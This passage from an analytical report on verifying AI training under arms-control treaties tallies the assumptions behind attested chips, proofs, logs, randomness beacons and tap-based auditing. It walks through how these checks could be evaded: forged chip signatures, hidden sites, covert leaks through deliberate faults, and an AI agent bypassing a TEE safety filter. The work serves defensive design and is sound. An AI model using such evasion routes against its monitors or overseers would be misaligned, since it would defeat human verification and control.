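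S1 is therefore a single point of failure in the first three designs, including one whose proofs use no elliptic curves. If S1 fails in the fourth, the verifier loses the evidence that connects the records to particular chips and most of its protection against a prover that falsifies only a few segments.

Because the weaknesses have always existed, past claims are also in doubt. A state that discovered them first could have forged signatures before December 2026 without leaving a trace in any log. If the prover ever sent model weights over a connection protected only by a 256-bit curve, it also risks losing their secrecy, because anyone who recorded the traffic might one day be able to read it.

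### How long an assumption can last

Analysts often trust a cryptographic assumption because experts have attacked it for many years without success. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gives a reason to use a measure other than years of expert study. It reports that researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate in a NIST competition for additional post-quantum signatures. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, experts had studied HAWK for more than two years. The model found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000 in usage fees. One AI agent initially dismissed the key idea as infeasible, and another worked out how to use it. The person in charge was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly managed the project.

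The second result concerned AES, the cipher that server chips use to encrypt their memory. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster, but it works on a research version with seven rounds of scrambling. Full AES has at least ten rounds, and no system in use is at risk.

Researchers needed weeks to validate these findings. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that some attacks take longer to confirm because they can't be tested directly. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key, but the AES attack is impossible to run to completion, so confirming it depends on mathematical argument. Even a computer-checked proof is reliable only if its formal statement of the theorem is correct.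 Treaty partners who heard of a new attack might therefore have to decide whether to keep accepting claims before anyone could tell them whether the attack worked.

Poseidon, a hash function designed to make proofs about hashes efficient, deserves more scrutiny than AES does. It is much younger than SHA-256, and its few, simple equations make proving easier but also give attackers more algebraic structure to exploit. The Ethereum Foundation has offered bounties for attacks on weakened versions.

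On November 30, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie HAWK and two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. One paper describes a new quantum attack on those two standards, and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, examined the papers before publication. The panel called the attack "galactic", meaning faster in theory but requiring far too much computation to use. Even against the lowest security levels, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations. The panel found no new attack for ordinary computers. The lattice papers are unrelated to the weaknesses that the NSA warned about, but many people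 confused the two because of the timing.

Experts disagree about how far to trust the replacements. Schneier was surprised by the NSA's advice at first, because post-quantum algorithms are newer and less studied, which could make them easier for AI to break. Valsorda is encouraged by the lattice papers, since they show that the AI companies have been attacking these standards and that the best they found was a galactic attack. Valsorda's argument is stronger for now, because a few months of attacks by the strongest models may well test an algorithm better than years of human review, as the case of HAWK suggests.

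That kind of reassurance depends on researchers publishing what they find, and they are becoming more reluctant to do so. int08h quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI are restricting access to their recent findings and training their commercial models to refuse such work. There are good reasons for these restrictions, but they don't bind a state with its own models, and a verifier will be able to infer less from the absence of a published attack than before.

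A treaty should therefore set a review date for each cryptographic assumption and specify in advance how to replace it. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends planning for such changes, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, judges readiness by the ability to switch algorithms rather than by confidence in any one of them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier schedule.

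Verification hardware will be slower to change than the web. Hurst says Chrome could set such an early deadline because each browser maker can decide alone which authorities to trust, most certificates expire within months, and browsers already accept other algorithms. In a treaty, two rivals have to agree on the date, and either can delay. Chips stay in service for years, and their signature algorithm depends on hardware or firmware that only the vendor can change. Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to its confidential computing products, according to Tom's Hardware, but this will not help servers already installed.

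The size of the new signatures is no obstacle. Hurst gives 64 bytes for a P-256 signature and 3,309 bytes for ML-DSA at its middle security level. For 10,000 training records, the total signature size would rise from 640 kilobytes to about 33 megabytes.

### The same hash in every layer

H is the only cryptographic assumption that every design in this stack needs. Chips commonly measure software with SHA-384, logs use SHA-256, and NIST's beacon uses SHA-512. These functions belong in one row because they are all from the SHA-2 family and share a basic design, so a discovery about that design could weaken them together. SHA-3, which NIST chose later, works quite differently and would belong in its own row.

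The hardware, proofs and log need a collision-resistant hash, but the rule that uses a beacon value to select 300 segments needs only a hash whose outputs look random. A function could lose collision resistance and still produce random-looking outputs. Collisions in SHA-256 would therefore leave the sample fair but make the proofs about it unreliable.

Using Poseidon throughout the log would simplify the proofs, but both the log and the proofs would then depend on the younger function. A stack that uses both functions needs a row for each.

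### One vendor or one government

Buying chips from two companies helps against a stolen certificate key or a fault in one company's firmware, but not against physical attacks that exploit a weakness in both designs. The Hacker News lists Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP among the technologies that the DDRop attack defeats with the same method. Intel and AMD had designed their protections separately but left the same gap.

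Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are also all American. T1, the assumption that vendors keep their secrets safe, is therefore nearly the same for a Chinese verifier whichever of the three made the chips.

Governments can interfere with other layers too. Suppose the log has seven witnesses, two from each state and three from neutral countries, and requires five signatures. To save money, the same seven organisations also run a randomness beacon that needs four of them to produce a value. Suppose also that the three neutral organisations all keep their keys on servers rented from a cloud company in the prover's country. One secret order to that company could give the prover's state the three organisations' keys for both the log and the beacon, without its having to corrupt each organisation separately. With the keys of its own two organisations, the state would have five of each type, enough to sign a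 false log and calculate every beacon value in advance.

Counting organisations is therefore not enough. For each witness and beacon operator, the table should record where its servers are, who supplies its cloud service and software updates, and which courts could order it to cooperate. It should also list the operator's equipment. Petersson (2026) points out in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* that the security modules that store organisations' keys also rely on the cryptography now in doubt.

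### One verifier program

One final program probably checks the evidence from all the layers and prints "accept" or "reject". An error in that program can make it accept a false claim even if the chips, the log and the mathematics all work correctly. Suppose it rejects a claim only if one of the proofs the prover sent is invalid, and doesn't check that there are as many proofs as selected segments. If the prover sends an empty list, the program finds no invalid proof and accepts the claim.

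This program is also a convenient target for the prover's intelligence service, which could tamper with one computer in the verifier's capital instead of attacking four layers. Reviewing the source code would not reveal a later change to the installed copy.

Other treaty members can repeat the checks on any public evidence, including the log and the choice of segments, but not checks that relied on live challenges from the verifier. If they run the same program, they will repeat its mistakes.

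The chip and proof layers also both depend on the code the parties agree to train with. The chips attest that they ran this code, and the proofs show that they ran it correctly. If the prover hid a function in the code and the verifier's reviewers missed it, both layers would still confirm a run that did something the verifier never meant to allow.

### Chips outside the monitored sites

S4 does not affect the narrow claim about 10,000 logged segments, which does not cover unlogged training. But a verifier usually wants to conclude that the other state is keeping to the agreement, and that conclusion depends heavily on where the other state's chips are.

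Whether hidden chips are "relevant" depends on what they could do. If a declared data centre had 100,000 chips and a secret one had 10,000 of the same type, the secret site would need roughly ten months for a run that took the declared site one month. That delay might be acceptable under a treaty meant to prevent a sudden lead, but not under one that bans a certain kind of model altogether. Better training methods would shorten the ten months, so a hidden site that was harmless when the parties signed could become important without any new chips.

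The prover could also complete the declared training honestly, pass every check, then copy the final weights to a hidden site and train the model further for a forbidden purpose. Even perfect records of the declared training would not reveal this further training. Adapting a finished model usually takes much less computing power than training one from scratch, so a small site might be enough.

Evidence for S4 has to come from outside the stack, such as from chip makers' sales records, electricity use, satellite images, inspections and spies. Chips that a state rents abroad through another company would not appear in any of its own buildings. These sources can reveal a hidden site but cannot prove that none exists, so a verifier that finds nothing must still judge how likely it was to detect one.

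## A full tally for one stack

Several published systems come with a list of the assumptions their checks rely on. Both the lists and their gaps are a useful starting point for a treaty verifier.

### How published systems declare their assumptions

*OVIG*, the replay check for outsourced training, lists six assumptions, A1 to A6. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) lists five for a platform that runs language models for customers. On this platform, an operator deposits money, runs the model and publishes an encrypted record. Anyone who doubts the result has a fixed period to make a committee rerun the model.

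| Subject | OVIG | EigenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed records | A1: nobody can change a published commitment | – |
| Choice of what to check | A2: the provider cannot predict it | – |
| Honest group | A3: most of the committee | Holders of two-thirds of the deposited money |
| Comparing two runs | A4: somebody calibrated the boundary honestly | The same request on the same type of chip gives identical output |
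| Evidence | A5: the provider keeps and discloses what a replay needs | A storage network keeps every record available |
| Motives | A6: everyone is economically rational | – |
| Secrecy | – | The verifiers' TEEs work; too few key holders collude to rebuild the decryption key |

*OVIG* numbers its assumptions and ties each claim to the ones it depends on. For instance, a provider can change its evidence or predict the audit only if A1 or A2 fails. But the numbering does not show how much depends on each assumption. At one setting *OVIG* recommends, the committee opens 25 of the 500 intervals in a million-step run, so a single false interval escapes 95% of the time. Security at this setting therefore depends mostly on A6, and the deposit meant to make cheating unprofitable is about $493.

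The list also omits the assumption that nobody can do harm while staying inside the boundary. The verifier must make this assumption because the boundary in use is three times as wide as the honest differences it is based on. Attacks on three models, with 100 targets each, all failed, which supports the assumption.

EigenAI's list has larger gaps. The platform accepts any result that nobody challenges in time, but its five assumptions don't include that somebody will challenge false results. One honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, as Alves and colleagues write, but that verifier can still be outvoted. A result stands if two-thirds of the committee approve it, and the committee is a sample of the depositors. Suppose dishonest depositors hold 30% of the money, and nine committee members are drawn at random in proportion to deposits. Dishonest members would have the six votes needed to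 approve a false result about 2.5% of the time.

Alves and colleagues also include a table of who can read customers' data, which lists the operator as unable to read it. But the operator runs the model on the customer's prompt, so the entry can be right only if the operator's machine hides the prompt from the operator. The assumption about TEEs covers only the verifiers' machines.

Song labels every technical claim about FlashProve-Next, the system for checking commercial AI answers, rather than compiling a single list. Each claim is marked as a definition, a proof on paper, a proof checked by Lean, an assumption, a measurement on a named machine, an estimate or an open question. A reader can therefore see what the headline error of 2^-40 depends on. Lean has checked how the errors from the separate steps add up, but the strength of the proximity test is an assumption, and nobody has yet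 linked the code that builds the equations to the abstract equations in the Lean proof.

Song also records which property each assumption protects. For example, it assumes that the GPU's software keeps rounding errors within published limits. If that assumption fails, honest proofs fail, but false ones still do not pass. It did fail in the default configuration of PyTorch, a standard AI library, where 2,268 of 3,024 results in one test broke the limits, the worst by a factor of 31. Because Song had already worked out what such a failure would affect, the discovery cast no doubt on soundness. However, the labels do not show whom a reader has to trust or when someone should recheck an assumption. The label "Assume" covers both the ideal behaviour of a hash function and the behaviour of one company's GPU software.

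### Eight columns

A treaty tally can combine numbered rows with evidence labels and add what these systems leave out. Here is the full row for the chips' signing keys.

| Column | Entry for T6 |
|---|---|
| Assumption | No listed chip has leaked its signing key |
| Layer | Secure hardware |
| Property protected | Soundness |
| Who must be trusted | The inspectors, and everyone who handled the machines before them |
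| Evidence | Researchers took keys from similar chips with equipment costing under $1,000 |
| What happens if it fails | The prover can sign invented records |
| How anyone would notice | Probably nobody would |
| Review date | The next inspection, or within days of a new published attack |

The entry on whether anyone would notice a failure deserves more attention than it usually gets. The parties can repair the damage and repeat the check only if they notice the failure, so for failures they can't see, they have to rely on prevention.

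A tally also needs an exact claim at the top. In the running example, the claim is that the listed chips ran all 10,000 logged segments without departing from the declared code, data or order in any way that matters to the agreement. The claim specifies the listed chips because a prover that could forge their signatures might log a genuine run of the declared code, done elsewhere, while the listed chips trained a forbidden model. The claim would then be false even though every succinct argument was true.

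The basic design runs one recording program on servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Its proofs are hash-based, with parameters in the range proved safe. The verifier stores the log's root itself, so the design needs no log witnesses. The sample comes from drand combined with the verifier's own random number. The tally leaves out two backups that the verifier cannot count on: memory protection against physical access (T8) and the removal of chips with stolen keys (T7). Where earlier rows overlapped, only one row now covers the shared part.

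Five evidence labels, adapted from Song's, keep the table short:

- Proved: a theorem covers it.
- Checked: the parties can confirm it themselves.
- Tested: people have looked for faults and repaired any they found.
- Judged: it rests mainly on somebody's opinion.
- Doubtful: there is serious evidence against it.

Every row protects soundness. The letters stand for the hardware (T), the proofs (P), the log (L), the beacon (B) and assumptions that several layers share (H and S).

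| Row | Assumption | Who must be trusted | Evidence | If it fails, the prover can | Who would notice | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nobody gives the prover the vendors' keys | Intel, NVIDIA, the US government | Judged | Certify chips that do not exist | Probably nobody | Yearly |
| T2 | The firmware measures software correctly | Intel | Tested | Run a different recorder | Outside researchers | Each firmware release |
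| T3 | The expected measurement belongs to the reviewed recorder | Both sides' reviewers | Checked | Run a different recorder | Anyone who rebuilds it | Each version |
| T4 | The GPU is sound and attached to the machine that reports it | NVIDIA | Judged | Train on unprotected GPUs | Inspectors | Each inspection |
| T5 | The evidence comes from a listed chip in the declared data centre | Inspectors | Checked | Bring in records from elsewhere | The verifier | Each run |
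| T6 | No listed chip has leaked its key | Inspectors | Judged | Sign invented records | Probably nobody | Each inspection |
| T9 | Seals and guards keep the prover out of the machines | Inspectors, guards | Judged | Steal keys or alter memory | Whoever finds a broken seal | Each inspection |
| H | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | – | Tested | Swap the data behind a record | Cryptographers, if they publish | Every six months |
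| P1 | The hash that sets the proofs' challenges acts like a random oracle | – | Judged | Prove false statements | Cryptographers, if they publish | Every six months |
| P4 | The proximity test is as strong as the parameters assume | Those who checked the theorem | Proved | Prove false statements | Mathematicians | Each change of parameters |
| P5 | The equations allow only correct runs | Proof engineers | Tested | Prove false segments | Auditors | Each version |
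| P6 | The compiler preserves the program's meaning | The compiler's authors | Tested | Prove the wrong program | Auditors | Each version |
| P7 | No forbidden computation fits within the rounding tolerance | The designers | Judged | Hide small changes | Probably nobody | Yearly |
| L2 | The verifier stores the root before the draw | The verifier's staff | Checked | Replace records after the draw | The verifier | Each run |
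| L3 | Somebody checks every entry | The verifier's staff | Checked | Leave faulty records in the log | Other treaty members | Each run |
| L4 | The recorder logs every segment once and truthfully | Its authors and reviewers | Tested | Omit or repeat segments | Reviewers | Each version |
| L5 | The parties fix the code, data, tolerance and run numbers in advance | Both states | Checked | Choose convenient rules later | The verifier | Each run |
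| B1 | At least one random value stays unknown until the root is fixed | drand's operators or the verifier's staff | Judged | Run only the selected segments honestly | Probably nobody | Yearly |
| B2 | The prover cannot steer the draw | The treaty's drafters | Checked | Get a convenient sample | The verifier | Each run |
| B3 | Each run gets one draw | The verifier's staff | Checked | Redraw until lucky | The verifier | Each run |
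| B4 | The parties fix the sources, time and selection program in advance | Both states | Checked | Pick a convenient value | The verifier | Each run |
| B5 | Any violation that matters takes at least 100 false segments | The treaty's technical advisers | Judged | Cheat in a few segments | Probably nobody | Yearly |
| S1 | Nobody can compute private keys on 256-bit elliptic curves | – | Doubtful | Certify chips that do not exist | Perhaps only governments | Now |
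| S3 | The verifier's program carries out every check | Its programmers | Tested | Get any claim accepted | Anyone who runs a separately written program | Each version |

### Where the layers meet

The assumptions in all 24 rows could hold even if the chip's signature, the log entry and the proof concerned different computations. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) examines a small case of this problem. One AI agent in a company handles a client's order, and another must confirm that the order is below a $10 million limit without learning the amount. The first agent commits to the amount and then generates, in about six milliseconds, a zero-knowledge proof that the committed number is within the limit.

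The proof covers only the number the agent committed to. An agent with an order for $12.5 million could commit to $7 million and truthfully prove that $7 million is under the limit. The company's database has the right figure and the mathematics is correct, but neither ensures that the proof uses the figure in the database.

Gopalakrishna's remedy is to run the program that reads the database in a TEE and tie its attestation and the proof to each other. The attestation includes a hash of the commitment, the rule, the order's reference and a one-time number. The proof's challenges depend on a hash of the attestation. Both use the same one-time number, so an agent cannot pair a fresh attestation with an old proof. The tests used a mock attestation authority whose secret anyone can derive, so they show that the components work together, but not that any real hardware is secure.

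An early version had a bug at this point. The prover always tied its proof to the attestation, but the gateway, the program that checks proofs, expected this only when the company had registered a rule about which prover software to accept. Without such a rule, every honest proof failed. Tests of the separate parts missed the bug, but a test of the whole system found it. If the gateway instead failed to compare the proof with the attestation, the bug would be harder to find, because every honest test would pass and only someone who deliberately submitted mismatched evidence would discover it.

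Even when the binding works, it shows which program made the commitment, not what data that program received. A TEE on Amazon's Nitro system has no network connection or file system of its own, so all its data passes through a host computer that might alter it. Gopalakrishna would have the TEE open an encrypted connection to the database, after checking an identity built into the measured program. That is enough within a company that can trust its database, but under a treaty the database also belongs to the prover, so an authentic connection to it proves little. The recorder therefore has to hash the data the GPUs actually used, and the proof has to compare that hash with a declaration made before the run.

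The recorder also has to be secure against the program running beside it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a TEE to show that a safety filter checked an AI agent's answer. The developer loads its private agent after the chip has measured the filter. If a flaw in the filter program lets the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent can bypass the filter and the attestation will still look valid. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text-only agents with no executable code. Training code has to be executable, so the designers of a training recorder would have to isolate it instead.

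These joints add four rows.

| Row | Assumption | Who must be trusted | Evidence | If it fails, the prover can | Who would notice | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | The training code cannot interfere with the recorder | The recorder's designers | Tested | Make the recorder sign false hashes | Reviewers | Each version |
| J2 | The recorder hashes the data and states that the GPUs used | The recorder's designers | Judged | Show it permitted data and train on other data | Probably nobody | Each version |
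| J3 | The signature, log entry and proof carry the same run, segment and hash | The designers of the formats | Checked | Combine pieces of different runs | The verifier | Each run |
| J4 | The recorder and the proof divide the record in the same way | Both engineering teams | Tested | Pass off code as data | Auditors | Each version |

J4 is about how the code and data are laid out. If the recorder joins them without marking where the code ends, a short program with a lot of data and a longer program with less data can produce the same bytes, and therefore the same hash.

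Six of the 28 assumptions (T1, T6, P7, B1, B5 and J2) could probably fail without anybody noticing. The verifier's evidence for these six is also the weakest, because they all rest on judgement.

### The formula and its cut sets

Eleven rows are about the recorder, and the other 17 cover everything else:

recorder works = S1 and T1 and T2 and T3 and T4 and T5 and T6 and T9 and L4 and J1 and J2

rest works = H and P1 and P4 and P5 and P6 and P7 and L2 and L3 and L5 and B1 and B2 and B3 and B4 and B5 and S3 and J3 and J4

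sound if recorder works and rest works

The basic design needs every row to be true, so each row is a cut set by itself and the design has 28 single points of failure. The rows omit the assumption that no government or company controls several layers (S2) because it matters only when a design has a backup that such a controller could destroy. If each row independently had a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false would be 1 − 0.98^28, or about 43%.

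Now suppose that a neutral country builds a second recorder. It is a sealed box on the cables between the servers and their storage, which hashes the data and states of each segment and signs the result with ML-DSA, which uses no elliptic curves. The verifier accepts a segment only if both records agree. J3 and J4 now have to hold for both records, and the box brings four assumptions of its own:

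- R1: its maker has not given its key to the prover.
- R2: the traffic on the cables is enough to tell what the chips ran.
- R3: neutral guards keep the prover out of the box.
- R4: nobody can forge its signatures.

R2 is demanding, because a server might hold data that never crosses the cables. The formula becomes

sound if rest works and (recorder works or (R1 and R2 and R3 and R4))

The 17 rows outside the recorder remain single points of failure. Each of the other 11 now leads to failure only together with one of the box's four assumptions, which gives 11 × 4 = 44 cut sets of two. For example, a leaked chip key now causes a failure only if the box's key has also leaked or one of the box's other three assumptions fails.

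Suppose next that the box's maker uses P-256 signatures because it already has a chip that produces them. Intel's attestations rely on the same curve, so R4 is now the same assumption as S1:

sound if rest works and S1 and ((the other ten recorder rows) or (R1 and R2 and R3))

S1 is again a single point of failure, even though two countries built the recorders separately. T9 would also become one if the same team of inspectors guarded both.

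| Design | Single points of failure | Cut sets of two | Chance of failure, 2% for every row | Chance of failure, 20% for S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recorder | 28 | 0 | 43% | 54% |
| Two recorders, different signatures | 17 | 44 | 30% | 31% |
| Two recorders, both on 256-bit curves | 18 | 30 | 31% | 44% |

S1 has been in serious doubt since December 2026. With S1 at 20%, the shared curve removes more than half of the second recorder's benefit, whereas with every assumption at 2%, sharing the curve seems to worsen the result by only one percentage point. None of these figures includes the 4.7% chance that an honest draw misses 100 false segments.

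### The prover's tally

The prover needs a separate list of the assumptions its secrecy depends on. It keeps the machines in its own building, so it needs the chips' memory protection mainly against inspectors, which T11 covers.

| Row | Assumption | Whom the prover must trust | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | The chips contain no hidden channel | Intel, NVIDIA, the US government | Outsiders copy the weights |
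| Q2 | The recorder releases only hashes and signatures | Its authors and reviewers | Secrets leave with the records |
| Q3 | Failures and delays do not depend on secret data | The designers | Each one gives something away |
| T10 | The random numbers that hide logged data are unpredictable | Intel | The verifier can test guesses about the data |
| T11 | Inspectors attach no devices of their own | Inspectors | They copy the weights |
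| P8 | The proofs and the proving software reveal nothing | Proof engineers | The verifier learns about the weights or data |
| L8 | The number and timing of entries give away nothing important | The treaty's drafters | Rivals learn about the schedule |

Q3 comes from a problem that Song analyses. If an honest proof sometimes fails because of rounding in the hidden computation, the failure reveals information about that computation. Even if this happens only once in a million answers, someone who can send a million requests has a good chance of learning something.

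A designer can cap what leaks this way by limiting the number of possible answers. In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), an AI auditor inside a TEE reads a company's private files and may give an outside verifier only one of four replies: true, false, unsure or error. Each reply carries at most 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. But the cap applies per session, and seven such sessions would allow enough yes-or-no questions to read out a 256-bit key. The cap also doesn't count what leaks through how long each answer takes. Rowstron suggests a constant response time but did not implement it.

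In the running example, each of the 300 selected segments passes or fails, which reveals at most 300 bits. If the verifier could also distinguish 1,000 arrival times for each segment's proof, that would add about 10 bits per segment, or 3,000 in all. This is tiny compared with the size of a model with billions of weights, but it might be enough to answer a few well-chosen questions about the training data.

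The two tallies share no rows, but some people appear in both. The verifier relies on the inspectors to keep the prover out of the machines, while the prover relies on them not to leave anything inside. Like a second chip vendor, the second recorder helps the verifier but adds to the prover's risk. The prover's single points of failure rise from seven to nine, because the recorder must keep no readable copy of the traffic and its neutral guards must not copy any. If each row has a 2% chance of failing, the risk to secrecy rises from 13% to 17%.

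### Missing rows and invented numbers

One objection to such a tally is that the assumption that fails will be one nobody wrote down. FlashProve-Next was nearly an example, because its design originally assumed that inputs would not be chosen to make the checks trivial. It checks each block only against that block's own inputs, so a cheat in one test could skip every other layer of a model and supply zeros as inputs to the missing steps. Nearly all the checks passed, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. The cheat saved 38% of the computing, and the system counted about 0.01% of the work as bad. Song then changed the accounting so that a block also counts as bad when the steps that feed it fail.

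The objection is correct, but it applies to any system, with or without a list. A list at least gives critics something to add to. To estimate how many assumptions are missing, two teams could write the tally separately and compare. If one found 24 assumptions, the other found 21, and 18 appeared in both, the usual estimate of the total would be 24 × 21 / 18, or 28. The teams would have found 27 between them, which suggests that about one is missing. The true number could be higher, because teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

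The tally can also include a row for anything important it has missed. If the chance of such an omission is 10% in both designs, the total risk is 49% with one recorder and 37% with two. But a more complicated design probably has more overlooked problems. If adding the second recorder raised that 10% to about 27%, it would no longer be worthwhile. Whether the increase would be that large is a judgement, but one specific enough for people to argue about.

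The other objection is that the probabilities are invented, and that multiplying them makes the result look more precise than it is. This is hard to dispute for the totals. With one recorder, the total risk is 13% if every row has a 0.5% chance of failing and 76% if every row has a 5% chance. The rows are also not independent, since a broken seal (T9) makes a leaked key (T6) more likely. A total such as 43% is therefore not reliable enough to give a minister as the stack's chance of failure.

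The comparison between designs is more reliable. The second recorder reduces the risk from 13% to 8% at the low end of that range, and from 76% to 62% at the high end. The cut sets need no probabilities, and they still show that two recorders with the same signature scheme share a weakness. A published tally could therefore leave out the total and give the cut sets, along with a range for each judged row and the name of the person who chose that range.

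## Exchanging assumptions and duplicating layers

A designer who doubts an assumption in the tally can replace the component that depends on it or add a backup. Replacing the component removes that assumption but introduces others. Adding a backup keeps the assumption but makes the stack less dependent on it, as long as the two components don't fail for the same reason.

### Four exchanges

| Exchange | Leaves the tally | Enters the tally | Main cost |
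|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based to hash-based proofs | Hard elliptic curve problems (P2), an honest ceremony participant (P3) | A strong enough proximity test (P4) | Proofs grow from about a kilobyte to hundreds of kilobytes |
| Attested hardware to re-execution | Vendors' keys (T1), firmware (T2), chips' signing keys (T6) | Reproducible training, another record of what ran, a safe place to rerun it | The prover's weights enter a machine that the verifier relies on |
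| Public beacon to the verifier's own random number | An honest majority of beacon operators | A secret, working random number generator; a verifier that chooses fairly (B7) | Other countries cannot tell whether the choice was random |
| Elliptic curve to post-quantum signatures | Hard problems on 256-bit curves (S1) | Hard lattice problems, newer software | Signatures grow from 64 to 3,309 bytes |

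Moving to hash-based proofs is the easiest exchange to recommend. With cautious settings, P4 then rests on a published theorem, and a treaty verifier can handle the larger proofs. The exchange would not prevent a mistake in the equations like the one in Zcash.

The basic design combines the beacon with the verifier's own number because replacing the beacon with that number would move a risk from one party to the other.

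Switching entirely to post-quantum signatures would remove S1 only if every component switched, and it would make the hardness of lattice problems a new single point of failure. Signing each record with both kinds of algorithm avoids this, because a forger has to break both. Adding a 64-byte P-256 signature to an ML-DSA one adds only 2% to its size. Since the warnings of December 2026, the larger curve P-384, with 96-byte signatures, looks like a better choice. The verifier must reject any record that lacks one of the two signatures, or the prover could leave out the one it can't forge. An honest record will then fail if either signing program has a fault.

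Giving up attested hardware is the most ambitious exchange. The verifier can rerun a segment on a machine it trusts and compare the result with the record, without relying on a chip vendor's signature. But neither rerunning a segment nor checking a succinct argument shows which chips did the original work, or what else they did. A design without attested chips therefore needs some other way to observe the prover's machines.

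### Cankaya's design without mutually trusted chips

Cankaya proposes such a design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The design is based on the view that rival states will not manage to build a complex chip that both trust. Researchers have hidden a malicious function in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Arms-control scientists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

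Cankaya therefore asks both sides to trust only parts that contain no logic. The main one is the optical splitter, which copies the light in one glass fibre into others and can be as simple as two fibres fused together. Another is the optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction. Either side can examine these parts under a microscope or take one to a laboratory. Each side supplies its own computers, and the splitters send the same data to both sides.

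The system works in five steps:

1. Network taps copy all the traffic on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. Simple fixed circuits hash the traffic a few packets at a time, without interpreting it.

2. The hashes leave through a splitter, so the prover sees exactly what the verifier's tap is sending. The prover recomputes each hash from its own copy of the traffic. Its equipment then converts the light to an electrical signal and back, at irregular times, to remove any message hidden in the light or the timing. Another splitter lets the tap confirm that the prover has not changed the hashes.

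3. The prover keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each stretch of hashes contains.

4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The prover feeds the data behind them into a sealed audit room in its own data centre, where at least three small clusters rerun the computation and check it against the agreed rules. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last.

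5. The clusters compare their verdicts, and a short result leaves the room only if they all agree.

The reruns have to match the original exactly, including how numbers were rounded. According to Cankaya, this requires a record of the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment when a finished model is answering requests. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction with a software emulator on a 4-billion-parameter model.

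The audit also needs fast chips, which may be untrustworthy. Cankaya proposes that a simple trusted device give a fast chip the inputs but withhold the prover's claimed result. A compromised chip then can't return the expected answer without computing it. It might still find the answer if the prover had hidden it in the inputs, so the trusted device should pass on as little as possible.

In the running example, the design would remove the rows about vendors' keys, firmware, GPU attestation and leaked chip keys (T1, T2, T4 and T6). T9, the row for seals and guards, would remain, and more would depend on it. The main rows it would add are below.

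| Row | Assumption | Protects | Evidence as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | No useful amount of data can bypass the taps by radio, power lines or other routes | Soundness | Cankaya thinks a limit below kilobits per second is much easier to achieve than zero |
| C2 | The splitters, isolators and cables are what they appear to be | Both | Both sides can inspect them |
| C3 | An honest computation gives the same result when rerun | Honest claims | Shown for a small model answering requests |
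| C4 | Nobody has altered the verifier's own devices in the prover's building | Soundness | Depends on guards and random inspections |
| C5 | Only the agreed result leaves the audit room | Secrecy | The room could be as small as three racks, which makes strict guarding practical |

Rivals can agree on these more easily than on the honesty of a chip maker, because both sides can look at a fibre or watch a door. Cankaya also wants a system that states could install within months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. But nobody has built the whole system, and it fits the running example imperfectly. The draft follows a single request to a finished model, whereas during training the chips exchange far more data with one another than with the outside. The taps would have to handle those fast internal links or surround the whole cluster. Taps around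 the cluster might capture the training data going in and the finished weights coming out, but little of the 10,000 segments in between.

As a fallback, Cankaya proposes replacing the audit room with zero-knowledge proofs once they are practical, so that the verifier's machines never handle the prover's data. This would remove C5 and bring back the rows for proofs. Cankaya starts from a published figure of 803 seconds for one GPU to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs from a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. However, the problem of reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside such a proof is still unsolved.

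### The leak through deliberate faults

If every cluster in the audit room must produce the same message before it can leave, each side needs to trust only its own cluster to block a bad one. A false "pass" can leave only if the verifier's cluster also produces it, and a message containing secrets can leave only if the prover's cluster does. But all the clusters handle the prover's data while they work, so secrecy also depends on the walls, filters and guards around them.

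A dishonest verifier's cluster can also leak information by failing on purpose. Its makers could program it to give a wrong verdict whenever the model's weights have a certain property. The comparison would then fail, no result would leave, and the verifier would learn about the property from the missing result. Cankaya counts each such event as a leak of one bit and proposes that the two sides agree on a limit for faults and investigate if it is exceeded.

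The limit has to be strict because the choice of which audit to spoil also carries information. If the verifier's cluster may fail on up to three of 300 segments, it can choose among about 4.5 million patterns of failure, enough to convey 22 bits. The prover can exploit the same allowance by making its own cluster disagree whenever a true verdict would expose it. In Cankaya's design, any disagreement therefore triggers an investigation.

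### A cheat who has to stay hidden

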